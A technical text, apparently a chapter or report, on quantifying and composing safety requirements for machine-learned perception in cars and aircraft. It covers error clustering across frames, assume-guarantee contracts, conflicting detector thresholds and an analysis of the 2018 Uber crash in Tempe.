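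The result for this scenario is a crash probability of at most 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. At 36,000 frames an hour, that is up to one crash in about 125 hours of driving. The bound rests on pessimistic assumptions, including a stopped car at every junction, and Salay and colleagues set no target for it to meet. Comparing such a figure with a budget of 10⁻⁸ is valid only if both are in the same unit.

Salay and colleagues also point out that independence fails for unusual cars, since a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. If the detector never recognises one car in a thousand, the share of missed frames rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice in a test of 1,479 frames. But the probability of a dangerous approach rises by 10⁻³, which is ten times the published total for ordinary and crowded scenes together.

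### How aviation sets failure budgets

Aircraft engineers have long divided failure budgets among components, but not among software programs. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains the practice and proposes extending it to learned components.

A *quantitative safety objective* is an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event, usually per flight hour. The limit is lower for events with more severe effects. For a failure of "minor" severity, such as one that slightly increases the crew's workload, the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. Engineers draw a fault tree, a diagram of the component failures that can combine to cause the event, and use it to divide the limit among the components. Later they check that the hardware stays within its share.

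Software is not given such a share. Hardware fails at random as it ages, and engineers can measure how often. But a programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur, and engineers remove it if they know about it. The guidelines for airborne software therefore use a *development assurance level* instead of failure probabilities. This level determines how rigorously developers must work to find and correct errors, and it rises with the severity of the possible failure.

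A trained network that no longer learns is as deterministic as other software, and gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image. Pai still considers a failure probability meaningful, because the images that the network gets wrong arrive with a certain frequency. Developers would try to remove all such errors from ordinary software, but they can't do so with a network. Pai expects regulators to demand both a development assurance level and a quantitative objective for learned components, and notes that existing guidance does not explain how to turn such an objective into a requirement on a model.

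The proposed method starts from a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The pilots also watch for signs, so a missing warning counts as minor. The fault tree gives the sign detector a failure limit of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With two signs assumed per flight, the limit becomes 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

The detector has to find the sign within 85 metres. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the pilot's reaction and the braking take up about 66 metres. The remaining 19 metres last 1.2 seconds, enough for twelve images. The component confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve. Pai treats the images as independent and calculates that the network may miss the sign in at most 12.4% of them. With a little margin, the requirement becomes a miss rate of at most 10%.

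At a miss rate of exactly 10%, the component would overlook about 1 sign in 20,000 if misses were independent, well within the limit of 1 in 5,000. If the network instead misses one sign in ten throughout the approach, it still meets the 10% requirement, but the component overlooks 500 times as many signs as the limit allows.

Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but says that the calculation only sets the requirements and that testers must verify the component with realistic, correlated images. This is a good but partial answer. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, so requirements derived from them represent the tolerable worst case. That doesn't follow, because a network with a blind spot can satisfy the limit per image and still violate the limit per taxi operation.

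The aircraft's safety depends on the requirement for the whole component, which Pai keeps alongside the one for single images. Testers can check this requirement directly. If the component confirms the sign in 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it meets the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai calculates that measuring the error rate per image with sufficient precision would take 26,393 independent images. An approach costs far more to record than an image, but testing on approaches requires no assumption about how errors cluster within an approach. A more severe failure would have a lower limit, and the number of approaches needed would rise in proportion.

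### Measuring how errors cluster

Testers can measure clustering only if their recordings keep the frames in order. Many datasets contain isolated images, and shuffling a test set destroys the order. With ordered frames, a few quantities show whether independence is plausible.

The simplest check is to compare how often the detector misses a frame overall with how often it misses one just after another miss. If both figures are 5%, successive misses are probably unrelated. If the detector misses 5% of frames overall but 90% of those that follow a miss, a run of misses lasts ten frames on average. Testers should also record the longest run in each encounter and plot the distribution of run lengths. Under the two-state model, the number of runs falls by a constant proportion with each extra frame of length. If the data contain more long runs than this, the average probably mixes brief lapses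 with objects that the detector never recognises, and engineers need a separate calculation for each, as Salay and colleagues recommend for typical and unusual cars.

Clustering also reduces how much evidence a dataset provides. Statisticians correct for it by dividing the total number of frames by 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of frames in each recording and r is the correlation between errors within a recording. With 100 recordings of 100 frames and a correlation of 0.5, the 10,000 frames carry about as much information as 200 independent ones.

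Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a laser-based car detector that kept its share of false detections within a limit in one condition, such as clear weather, would also do so in another, such as rain. When they counted every frame as independent, the data from KITTI and nuScenes, another public driving dataset, were enough to reach verdicts, including several violations. When they counted each continuous recording as one unit, neither dataset had enough recordings to show that the detector met any of the limits. Thousands of frames may therefore come from too few separate drives to support a claim that a detector meets its limit.

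### When there is too little data

One option is a bound that holds however the errors cluster. Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2020), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, consider a car that brakes as soon as its perception system reports an obstacle within the braking threshold. The car fails only if the system misses the obstacle in every frame of the approach, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the probability of a miss in the frame where a miss is least likely. If the car may have one collision in 100,000 km and meets one obstacle every 100 km, it is enough to show that the system misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 in that frame. If the true miss rate is half of this limit, testers need between 16,000 and 32,000 samples, depending on the confidence they require, for an 80% chance of proving that the system meets it.

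The same paper assumes independence for the opposite purpose. Since errors in neighbouring frames usually occur together, a calculation that treats frames as independent is optimistic. If a system misses its target even in this calculation, engineers can reject it without collecting more data. A system that meets the target in this calculation could still miss it in practice.

The bound is practical only for modest targets. For the lane-centring limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, testers would need five billion independent stretches of road without a failure. Testing the finished car is also impractical, because it would have to drive about 640 million hours without a failure to support a rate of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with 95% confidence. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers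 take their eyes off the road, and calls this problem the "approval trap".

Their solution is to change the design so that no single component needs such a low failure rate. In a simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian in time. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. From this, Werling and colleagues estimate that the combination fails about once in 100,000 encounters. Supporting that figure by testing the combination directly would take about 100,000 successful stops. The calculation counts encounters rather than frames, so errors that persist from frame to frame don't distort it, but it assumes that the three sensors fail independently.

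Extra recordings help only if they add new encounters. A longer recording of the same road adds frames but hardly any information, so testers should look for different vehicles, markings and weather, above all where they have already seen long misses. They can also inject misses of increasing length into a simulation of the whole car to find the longest miss the car tolerates. The simulation does not measure how often such misses occur, but testers learn from it which lengths to count.

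If the evidence still falls short, the component's developers should return the requirement to the system engineers, who can lower the speed, exclude the conditions in which misses persist, or assign more of the task to other components. Patel and Jung note that ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, requires a similar report when a component meets its safety requirements for only part of its possible inputs. Their test has three outcomes: the target holds in the new condition, it does not hold, or the data are inconclusive. A safety case also needs the third outcome, because otherwise a team with too few recordings will be tempted to assume that frames are independent and report that the target holds.

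## Stating what the component may assume about the rest of the system

The 95% target for stop signs depends on the decision component, and the lane-centring limits depend on the tracker. A *contract* records such dependencies by pairing an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee that holds whenever the assumption is true.

### The assume-guarantee rule

Suppose engineers split a car into two parts. M₁ contains the planner, the controller and the physical vehicle, and M₂ contains the camera and the neural network. P is the system safety requirement, and A is a condition on the network's outputs. The notation ⟨A, M, P⟩ means that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. The rule has two premises and a conclusion:

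- ⟨A, M₁, P⟩: the rest of the system is safe whenever perception satisfies A.
- ⟨true, M₂, A⟩: perception satisfies A without any further assumption.
- Therefore ⟨true, M₁ ∥ M₂, P⟩: the two parts running together are safe.

For the planner's developers, A is an assumption. For the network's developers, the same A is the allocated requirement.

Separate assurance is valid exactly when both premises hold for the same A: the component satisfies A, and the rest of the system is safe if it does. In the stop-sign example, A is that the detector finds the sign in at least five of the eight frames before the car must brake. The planner and brakes are safe if A holds. A score of 95% over all frames supports a different claim and does not establish A, since the misses may all fall on the same signs.

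The rule does not give engineers a way to find A. A must be strong enough that the planner and brakes are safe with any network that satisfies it, but weak enough that a real network can satisfy it.

### Computing the weakest assumption

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives the assumption A without analysing the network. Its example is an aircraft that steers itself along the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to the line, and a controller then turns left, turns right or goes straight. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never point more than 35 degrees away from it.

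Păsăreanu and colleagues model the controller and the aircraft as a state machine. In the simplest version, the aircraft is on the left, in the centre or on the right, and it points left, straight or right. They first check that the system is safe when every estimate is correct, so that any remaining violation must come from perception. The algorithm then has five steps:

1. Add an error state, which the model enters when the aircraft violates a safety property. Hide all events except those at the interface, which are the aircraft's true positions and the network's estimates.
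2. Work backwards from the error state. If the aircraft could get from some state to the error state without another estimate from the network, mark that state as an error too, since the network can no longer prevent the violation.
3. Merge histories that look identical at the interface. If any of the merged histories ends in an error, mark the merged state as an error.
4. Allow every sequence that the controller and aircraft can never produce, because it cannot cause harm.
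5. Delete the error state and all transitions into it. The remaining state machine is A.

This A is the *weakest assumption*. Within the model, a network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies A.

The weakest assumption permits many wrong answers. Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway, pointing right, and must turn left at once. The correct output is "right side, pointing right", but "centre, pointing right" and "right side, pointing straight" are also acceptable, because the controller still turns left. "Centre, pointing straight" is not acceptable, because the controller would go straight and the aircraft would leave the taxiway. An accuracy score would count all three wrong answers equally.

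The state machine for A also stays small when the model divides the taxiway more finely:

| Position zones | Possible network outputs | States in controller and aircraft model | States in A | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 31 | 93 | 8,919 | 91 | 0.4 s |
| 101 | 303 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

This establishes only the first premise. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the real network satisfies A, because the network is too complex and nobody can model the camera and the changing light precisely enough. They offer two substitutes. Testers can check conditions on single images, such as the list of acceptable answers above. These conditions are stricter than A, so a network that always met them would satisfy A, but testers can only sample images. Alternatively, engineers can use A as a monitor that checks the sequence of the network's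 estimates while the aircraft moves and aborts the run if the sequence violates A.

The monitor has no access to the aircraft's true position, so its version of A refers only to the estimates. A becomes stricter when less information is available at the interface. For some systems A is empty, meaning no condition on the estimates alone can guarantee safety.

To find out how often the monitor would intervene, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and used the error rates in a probabilistic model. The probability that the network violates A approaches 1 as the run gets longer, although more slowly for a more accurate network. In the one set of error rates they print, when the aircraft points right, the network recognises this only 52% of the time. Multiplying these rates through the model shows that the monitor would abort about 8% of runs by the second estimate.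 The safety guarantee still holds when the monitor aborts a run, but only if stopping on the taxiway is safe.

### Subtracting the parts that already exist

Engineers often know the contracts of most components and need the contract of the missing one. Pacti, a software tool that Incer, Badithela and colleagues presented in 2023, computes this contract with an operation called the *quotient*. Like division, the quotient finds the contract that, combined with the existing ones, yields the system contract.

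If the system contract has assumption A and guarantee G, and the existing part has assumption A′ and guarantee G′, then the missing component may assume A and G′ and must guarantee G and A′.

Suppose a car travelling at 70 km/h on a dry road must stop within 80 metres of the point where a stop sign comes into range. The brakes can stop it in 63 metres if the road is dry and the brake command is not interrupted. The missing perception and decision software must therefore issue the command within the remaining 17 metres, or 0.87 seconds. It must also keep the command active until the car stops, because the brakes' contract assumes this. An engineer who only subtracted the distances would miss this second obligation, and the resulting requirement would allow a detector to lose the sign halfway through braking.

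The quotient also exposes gaps in the system contract. If that contract did not mention a dry road, the missing component would have to guarantee that the road is dry. No detector can do that, so the engineers would know they had to restrict the operational design domain or lower the speed.

Pacti works with contracts written as linear inequalities, which suit distances and delays. Like the taxiing algorithm, it cannot supply the second premise for a camera network.

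### Bounding the probability of a crash

A real detector will sometimes violate any useful A, so Salay and colleagues calculate how often a violation leads to a crash. Their risk budget and linking expressions are part of the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template that connects the whole vehicle's safety case to a detector's test results.

The template describes each danger as a *hazardous misperception pattern*, which consists of a driving scenario and the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For each pattern, Salay and colleagues multiply three upper bounds:

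- the probability of a crash, given the scenario and the errors
- the probability of the errors, given the scenario
- the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving ends such a scenario.

The safety case must also show that the pattern includes every sequence of errors that could cause a crash in the scenario, because the product omits the risk from any sequence the pattern leaves out.

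In the stopped-car example, Salay and colleagues assume that every error sequence causes a crash, since they did not simulate how many are harmless. The probability of at least 14 missed frames, averaged over ordinary and crowded scenes, is 9.98 × 10⁻⁵. For exposure, they assume a stopped car at every junction and a junction every 500 metres. The approaching car travels 1.11 metres between frames, so 0.22% of frames end an approach. Multiplying these three probabilities gives a crash probability of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. This figure covers only missed detections, since the example assumes that the car correctly perceives the position and speed of any vehicle it detects.

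Hazards outside the list need their own bound. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on a United States catalogue of pre-crash situations, which covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6% could be the basis for the bound if crashes by human drivers are a reasonable guide to those of automated cars. They leave the bound unspecified in their worked example.

The calculation assumes that all other components work as designed. Suppose the tracker's developers shorten its memory from nine missed frames to five so that it discards false objects sooner. Ten missed frames are then enough for a crash, instead of 14. With the same detector, the crash bound rises about 64-fold, from one crash in 125 hours of driving to one in two hours. If instead a slippery road reduces the car's strongest braking from 2.86 to 2.4 m/s², the shortest dangerous interruption in braking drops from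 five frames to four, and the bound triples.

Salay and colleagues allow engineers to relax the assumption, for instance by adding a failure rate for the camera to the claims. The template also limits the work after retraining. If only the detector changes, testers have to remeasure only its error rates per frame, and the other bounds remain valid. An exception is a car that adapts its driving to the detector's weaknesses. If it avoids busy roads because its detector performs poorly there, it meets fewer crowded scenes, so a new detector can also change the exposure.

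### Perception contracts and the data behind them

A *perception contract* limits how wrong the estimates may be by specifying a set of permitted estimates for each true state of the vehicle, such as its position and heading. It must satisfy two conditions, which correspond to the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule. *Correctness* means that the vehicle stays safe whichever permitted estimates it receives. *Conformance* means that the real network's estimates always fall within the permitted sets.

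Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, build such contracts for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The aircraft starts its approach 2.3 kilometres from the runway and must stay within a series of shrinking regions. The algorithm samples the perception software's estimates in different light, fits a contract to them, and calculates every path the aircraft could take under that contract. If any path leaves the safe region, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller sets, discards lighting conditions in which perception performs badly, and fits a new contract. It stops when it finds either a contract that keeps the aircraft safe or a set of conditions in which the aircraft will violate the requirement.

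After twelve rounds, the algorithm found lighting conditions in which the contract guarantees a safe landing. Surprisingly, it discarded some conditions in ordinary daylight because the sun at certain angles made the runway too bright for the software. Sun at those angles helped the software in dim light. The aircraft violated the requirement in eight of ten simulated landings under discarded conditions.

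Li and colleagues prove correctness by calculation, but they measure conformance on samples. The safety theorem requires every estimate to fall within the contract. In the landing case, 92.4% of about 40,000 sampled estimates did. A standard statistical bound implies, with 99.9% confidence, that the true share is at least 91.5%. In a second case, a drone flying through a series of gates, only 72.4% of sampled estimates fell within the contract.

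During 30 further simulated landings, 98.6% of some 30,000 estimates fell within the contract. The other 410 violated the theorem's premise, about 14 per landing. All 30 landings were safe, though one left the set of paths that the contract allows. Thirty safe landings show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than one in ten would fail. The 98.6% figure also applies only while the aircraft encounters the same mix of positions and lighting as in the samples.

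*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) uses a perception contract to correct a car's estimates while it drives. The method reverses the contract so that, given an estimate, it returns all the true states that could have produced it. The car then acts as if the most dangerous of these were true. If the network estimates 30 metres to the vehicle ahead, and the reversed contract allows anything from 22 to 35 metres, the car brakes as if the vehicle were 22 metres away. The paper proves that this keeps the car safe if the network conforms to the contract.

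Tests of the method covered 54 simulated scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine clear-weather scenarios with the real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened the journeys by 2.8% on average.

Miao and colleagues attribute the twelve remaining failures to estimates that did not conform to the contract. On scenarios outside the training data, conformance was 91.2%. The reversed contract is itself a neural network, which they trained on about 5,000 examples, so this method uses one learned component to check another.

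Their results also show how strongly a contract depends on the rest of the system. Nine of the twelve failures occurred with one steering controller and none with another, although the perception networks, weather and roads were the same. Different controllers take the car to different positions, and the networks make errors from some of these positions that the contract does not cover. Conformance data collected with one controller may therefore be worthless for a car that uses another.

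### Contracts that cannot hold together

Engineers may be able to satisfy each component's contract separately but not all of them in the same car. Suppose that a traffic-light reader and a lane detector share a camera. The traffic-light reader assumes an exposure of at least 11 milliseconds, because LED lamps flicker and a shorter exposure may capture them while they are off. The lane detector assumes an exposure of at most 5 milliseconds, because lane markings blur at high speed if the exposure is longer.

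A formal proof may not reveal this conflict. If the assumptions contradict each other, they can never all hold, so the statement "if all the assumptions hold, the car is safe" is automatically true. Software that checks the statement will then confirm it even for a dangerous car. An assessor should therefore ask for at least one concrete configuration that meets all the assumptions at once, preferably one recorded from the actual vehicle.

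Engineers can resolve the camera conflict by alternating exposures or adding a second camera. Either fix changes the inputs to at least one network, so testers have to repeat the tests under the new assumption.

### Circular assumptions

A planner's developers may assume that the detector finds every obstacle within 65 metres, and therefore guarantee that the car will not exceed 70 km/h, a speed from which it can stop in 63 metres. The detector's developers measured the 65-metre range on recordings made at speeds up to 70 km/h, so their contract assumes that the car drives no faster. Each contract guarantees what the other assumes, so the car appears to be safe.

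But the two contracts also permit a car that travels at 100 km/h and detects obstacles only within 40 metres. The detector's guarantee does not apply because the car is too fast, and the planner's does not apply because the detection range is too short. Both components therefore satisfy their contracts, even though the car needs 129 metres to stop at that speed. A car could reach this state if the detector missed an obstacle, the planner treated the road as clear and accelerated, and the higher speed blurred the next images.

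R means that the range is sufficient, and V means that the speed is safe. Under the contracts, R implies V and V implies R. Both implications are true when R and V are both false, so together they prove neither R nor V.

Engineers can break the circle by ordering the guarantees in time. The detector's contract would guarantee sufficient range in the current frame if the speed has been safe in all earlier frames. The planner's contract would guarantee a safe speed in the current frame if the range has been sufficient in all frames up to and including that one. If the car starts from a standstill, the detector's guarantee holds in the first frame, so the planner's does too, and the argument extends to every later frame. This works only if neither guarantee ever fails. If the detector meets its guarantee in 99% of frames, nothing in the contracts ensures that the car recovers after the first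 failure.

It is simpler to justify one of the assumptions without using the other contract. A speed limiter that does not depend on perception could keep the car below 70 km/h, or testers could measure the detector's range at every speed the car can physically reach. Li and colleagues take the second approach. They acknowledge that their rule "may seem circular", because the contract has to cover all the states the aircraft can reach, and they use the contract to calculate those states. To avoid circularity, they start with a deliberately crude and generous estimate of the reachable states, test whether perception conforms to the contract in all of them, and then prove that the aircraft stays within a much smaller set. Perception therefore has to conform in many states the aircraft will never enter.

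An assessor can check for circular reasoning by drawing an arrow from each guarantee to every assumption it supports. Any closed loop needs either an argument over time or a justification from outside the loop.

### Influences that the interface does not mention

A contract constrains only what it states. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* points out that an error can satisfy the syntax of an interface and still invalidate later reasoning. Suppose a detector measures distances in metres from the camera, and an update changes the reference point to the front bumper, two metres ahead of the camera. The planner still receives a valid number, but if it continues to subtract two metres to get the distance from the bumper, it will brake too early. If the update instead changes the reference point from the bumper to the camera and the planner doesn't adjust,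 it will brake two metres too late.

The same paper recommends that a contract specify coordinate systems, units, how long an output remains valid, how the component expresses uncertainty, and what it outputs when it cannot determine the answer. If the interface allows only "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", a detector with a dirty lens has to output one of them even when it cannot determine which is correct.

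Physical influences that nobody thought of are harder to specify. In the taxiing model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and goes straight stays on the line. A network that ignored the camera and always output "centre, pointing straight" would therefore satisfy the weakest assumption. On a real taxiway, a crosswind would push the aircraft sideways, and the controller would never correct its course. The algorithm's result is correct for the model, which leaves out wind. The resulting contract doesn't show this omission, so engineers have to compare the model with measurements from the real aircraft.

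The detector's own effects on the vehicle can also be missing from the contract, as when its output changes the images it receives next.

### How far composition has got

The taxiing aircraft, the landing aircraft and the cruise control each have a single perception system, and the rest is conventional software or physics. A real car has many learned components that depend on one another. Păsăreanu and colleagues leave dividing a global assumption between such components, for example a camera network and a laser-scanner network, to future work.

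Herd and colleagues designed their method CUBICS for systems with many components. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain with high wind at night, and give each component a separate guarantee for every situation. Each guarantee records how often the component behaved correctly and how much evidence there is. For a guarantee with two outcomes, safe and unsafe, the uncertainty after n observations is typically 2/(n + 2), which is 20% after eight observations and 1% after 198. An engineer can then see when a good average comes from thousands of observations on clear days and very few on wet nights.

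The contract's assumptions are estimates of how likely each situation is. CUBICS calculates them by multiplying separate estimates for rain, wind and time of day, which is correct only if the three are independent. Rain and wind often occur together, so the calculation may underestimate how often a detector operates in both.

In a paper published in August 2026, Herd and colleagues suggest that a perception component's guarantees could in principle support a planner's assumptions. But they evaluate only individual components, in a synthetic example and with a real object detector.

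If perception violates its guarantee on at most a fraction ε₁ of journeys, and the planner violates its guarantee while its assumptions hold on at most a fraction ε₂, then the system fails on at most ε₁ + ε₂ of journeys, even if the failures are dependent. But both figures have to refer to whole journeys. In the landing example, 1.4% of estimates fall outside the contract, and a landing involves about 1,000 estimates. Adding the probabilities of violation for each estimate gives 14, which is useless as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. The developers would have to find out which sequences of violations are dangerous, as Salay and colleagues did for one scenario.

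*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, an October 2026 research agenda by fourteen specialists, calls such composition the central challenge once engineers have chosen what to verify. It adds that when engineers combine a statistical guarantee with others, they have to carry over its assumptions, such as the distribution of its test data. A planner's contract that relies on a detector's measured error rate would then have to state the weather, roads and speeds that the tests covered.

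The agenda also describes a benefit that makes contracts attractive to manufacturers: engineers would not have to verify the whole car again after retraining a detector, provided the new detector satisfies the same contract as the old one and its outputs keep the same meaning. In the cruise-control experiments, however, changing only the steering controller was enough to turn a successful correction into a collision or a lane departure. Engineers can therefore safely skip the repeat verification only if the contract also names the controller that testers used when they collected the data.

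## When requirements on the same component pull against each other

A component may be able to meet each guarantee in its contract but not all of them at once. The stop-sign detector must find real signs (SR1) and must not report signs that don't exist (SR2). Its developers can improve either result by making the other worse. Separate evidence for SR1 and SR2 therefore doesn't show that the detector meets both at once.

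### The detection threshold

A detector gives every possible object a confidence score and reports the object if the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, it reports more real objects, but also more false ones. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | Pedestrians missed | Frames with a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 1% |
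| 0.6 | 12% | 0.4% |

If the detector may miss at most 5% of pedestrians, the threshold can be no higher than 0.4. If it may report a false pedestrian in at most 1% of frames, the threshold must be at least 0.5. No threshold satisfies both limits, yet a team that measured misses at 0.4 and false detections at 0.5 would pass both tests.

In general, raising the detection threshold never lowers the miss rate and never raises the false-detection rate. Let t₁ be the highest threshold that meets the miss limit and t₂ the lowest that meets the false-detection limit. The detector can meet both limits only if t₂ ≤ t₁. Either limit is trivial to meet alone, because the detector can report everything to avoid missing anyone or report nothing to avoid false detections.

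Borg and colleagues set SMIRK's threshold at 0.448 so that the network would meet the limit of 0.1% false positives per image on 27,843 validation images. In the independent test, the network alone had a rate of 0.21%. The developers had tuned the threshold on three adult figures and a cylinder, but the test images showed a child, a construction worker, a woman in business clothes and other shapes. A threshold with little margin on the development data may therefore fail on new data.

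Measured against its four numerical requirements as written, SMIRK's component failed one with the anomaly detector and a different one without it. An assessor who received only the better result for each requirement would therefore see four passes.

### Waiting for several frames

Engineers can reduce false alarms without changing the threshold by making the car wait for several detections in a row before it brakes. Suppose, for illustration, that a camera delivers 30 frames per second, or 108,000 an hour, and the detector reports a non-existent pedestrian in 1% of them. It then makes 1,080 false detections an hour. If the car brakes only after three consecutive detections, and errors in successive frames are independent, the probability of three false detections in a row is 0.01³, so the car brakes for a non-existent pedestrian about once every nine hours.

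The same rule applies to real pedestrians. If the detector finds a pedestrian in 95% of frames, the probability of three consecutive detections is 0.95³, or 86%. When someone steps out from behind a van and the car has only three frames left to react, a car that brakes at the first detection misses the person once in 8,000 encounters, while a car that waits for three in a row misses them once in seven. With eight frames, the second car misses them about once in 280 encounters. Even when the detector makes no errors, the third detection comes 0.067 seconds after the first, by which time a car at 70 km/h has travelled 1.3 metres.

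Errors that persist from frame to frame change both results. Suppose the share of false detections is still 1%, but each one has a 90% chance of recurring in the next frame, perhaps because a poster of a person stays in view. The 1,080 false detections then form about 108 runs an hour. Of these, 87 last at least three frames, so the rule prevents only a fifth of the ghost braking.

If misses persist in the same way, the chance of three consecutive detections rises from 86% to 94%, because the detector finds most pedestrians in every frame. But a car that brakes at the first detection now misses 4% of the people who appear for only three frames. When errors persist, waiting for more detections causes fewer extra misses, but it also brings much less benefit. Testers need to run the rule on recorded sequences to find out whether errors persist.

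### Accuracy, robustness and response time

Larger networks often make fewer errors but take longer to process an image. SMIRK's developers chose a small version of the YOLOv5 detection network, with about 7.5 million parameters, because experiments by YOLOv5's publisher suggested that it offered the best balance between speed and accuracy. They required it to process at least ten images per second and judged that reacting any faster would have a negligible effect on the total braking distance.

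That is doubtful when an encounter is close. If a car travelling at 70 km/h brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 24 metres to stop, and a delay of a tenth of a second adds 1.9 metres. This is only 8% more, but if the car would otherwise have stopped just in front of a pedestrian, it would hit that person at about 20 km/h.

Accuracy tests on stored images don't reveal this conflict, because they don't limit how long the network can take. Developers may then compress the network to make it fast enough for the car's computer, and compression can change which errors the network makes. Testers have to measure accuracy and response time on the same version of the network, running on the hardware the car will use.

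SMIRK also has a conflict between robustness to unfamiliar objects and reliable detection of people. Once the anomaly detector has rejected an object, the software ignores it for the rest of the encounter. This prevents a traffic cone from being accepted in a later frame, but if the detector wrongly rejects a pedestrian, the software doesn't reconsider a tenth of a second later. SMIRK's false negative rate is calculated per image, so it doesn't reflect that a single wrong rejection can prevent the car from braking at all.

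### Averages that hide a failed requirement

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, define average precision as the area under a curve that plots precision P against recall R:

AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Testers draw the curve by varying the threshold, so average precision summarises the detector's performance at all thresholds, although the car uses only one. *Mean* average precision is the mean of average precision over all types of object.

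Requirement MLR1 sets a minimum score of 0.90 for the stop-sign detector. A detector that never reports a false sign but finds at most 92% of the real ones scores 0.92. It passes MLR1 but fails SR1 at every threshold, because SR1 requires it to find 95% of real signs. A second detector that finds up to 97% of signs, with one in twenty of its detections false at every threshold, also scores 0.92. If every test image contains one sign, this detector reports five false signs per 100 images at the threshold where it finds 95% of the real ones, but SR2 allows fewer than one.

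The score also depends on how many images without signs the testers include. Suppose a detector meets both limits by finding 95% of signs and reporting a false one in 0.5% of images. In 10,000 images that all contain a sign, it makes 9,500 correct detections and 50 false ones, a precision of 99.5%. If only 100 of the 10,000 images contain a sign, the same detector makes 95 correct detections and 50 false ones, a precision of 66%.

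Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that a single value can rarely define safe performance. They note that developers of a system that looks for disease in medical scans have to define an acceptable balance between missed cases and false alarms. MLR1 does not define that balance. A sounder specification would keep SR1, SR2 and SR3 as separate tests and apply all three at the threshold the car will use.

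Some researchers instead give more weight to dangerous errors. Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply an object's criticality, which depends partly on the time to collision, by the likely severity of a crash. On DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated accidents, precision and recall averaged more than 0.95, but the safety score for individual scenes fell as low as 0.02 because the detector missed highly critical objects. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a motorway scene in which the detector that found the fewest objects overall found the most collision-relevant ones. Conventional scores can therefore make a detector look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

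A weighted score is misleading if its weights are wrong. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) checks its metric against the collision rate in closed-loop simulation, where the detector's output affects what the car sees next. This kind of check makes a score more credible, but any single score can still hide a failed requirement. For instance, the severity term in EPSM covers collisions caused by missed objects, so engineers still need a separate limit on false alarms.

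### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 travelling at about 70 km/h. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the car's records that its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

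| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
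| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software discarded an object's previous positions whenever it changed the object's classification. It treated unknown objects as stationary and usually predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each standing still or moving with the traffic. The NTSB doesn't explain why Uber discarded the history. A plausible reason is that this avoided false predictions, and thus needless braking, when the software had confused two objects.

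Within its own braking limits, the car needed roughly 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in about 2.1 seconds at its current speed. When it was that far from the woman, it had been detecting her for three and a half seconds, long enough to calculate from her positions that she was crossing.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact and then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to verify the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. Afterwards, the software could use its maximum braking only if this would prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the speed of impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

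Removing the delay alone would not have lowered the impact speed much. Another safeguard against extreme manoeuvres limited abrupt braking by letting the deceleration grow by only 5 m/s² per second. A calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that immediate braking within this limit would have reduced the impact speed only to about 56 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted later, it would have been about 37 km/h.

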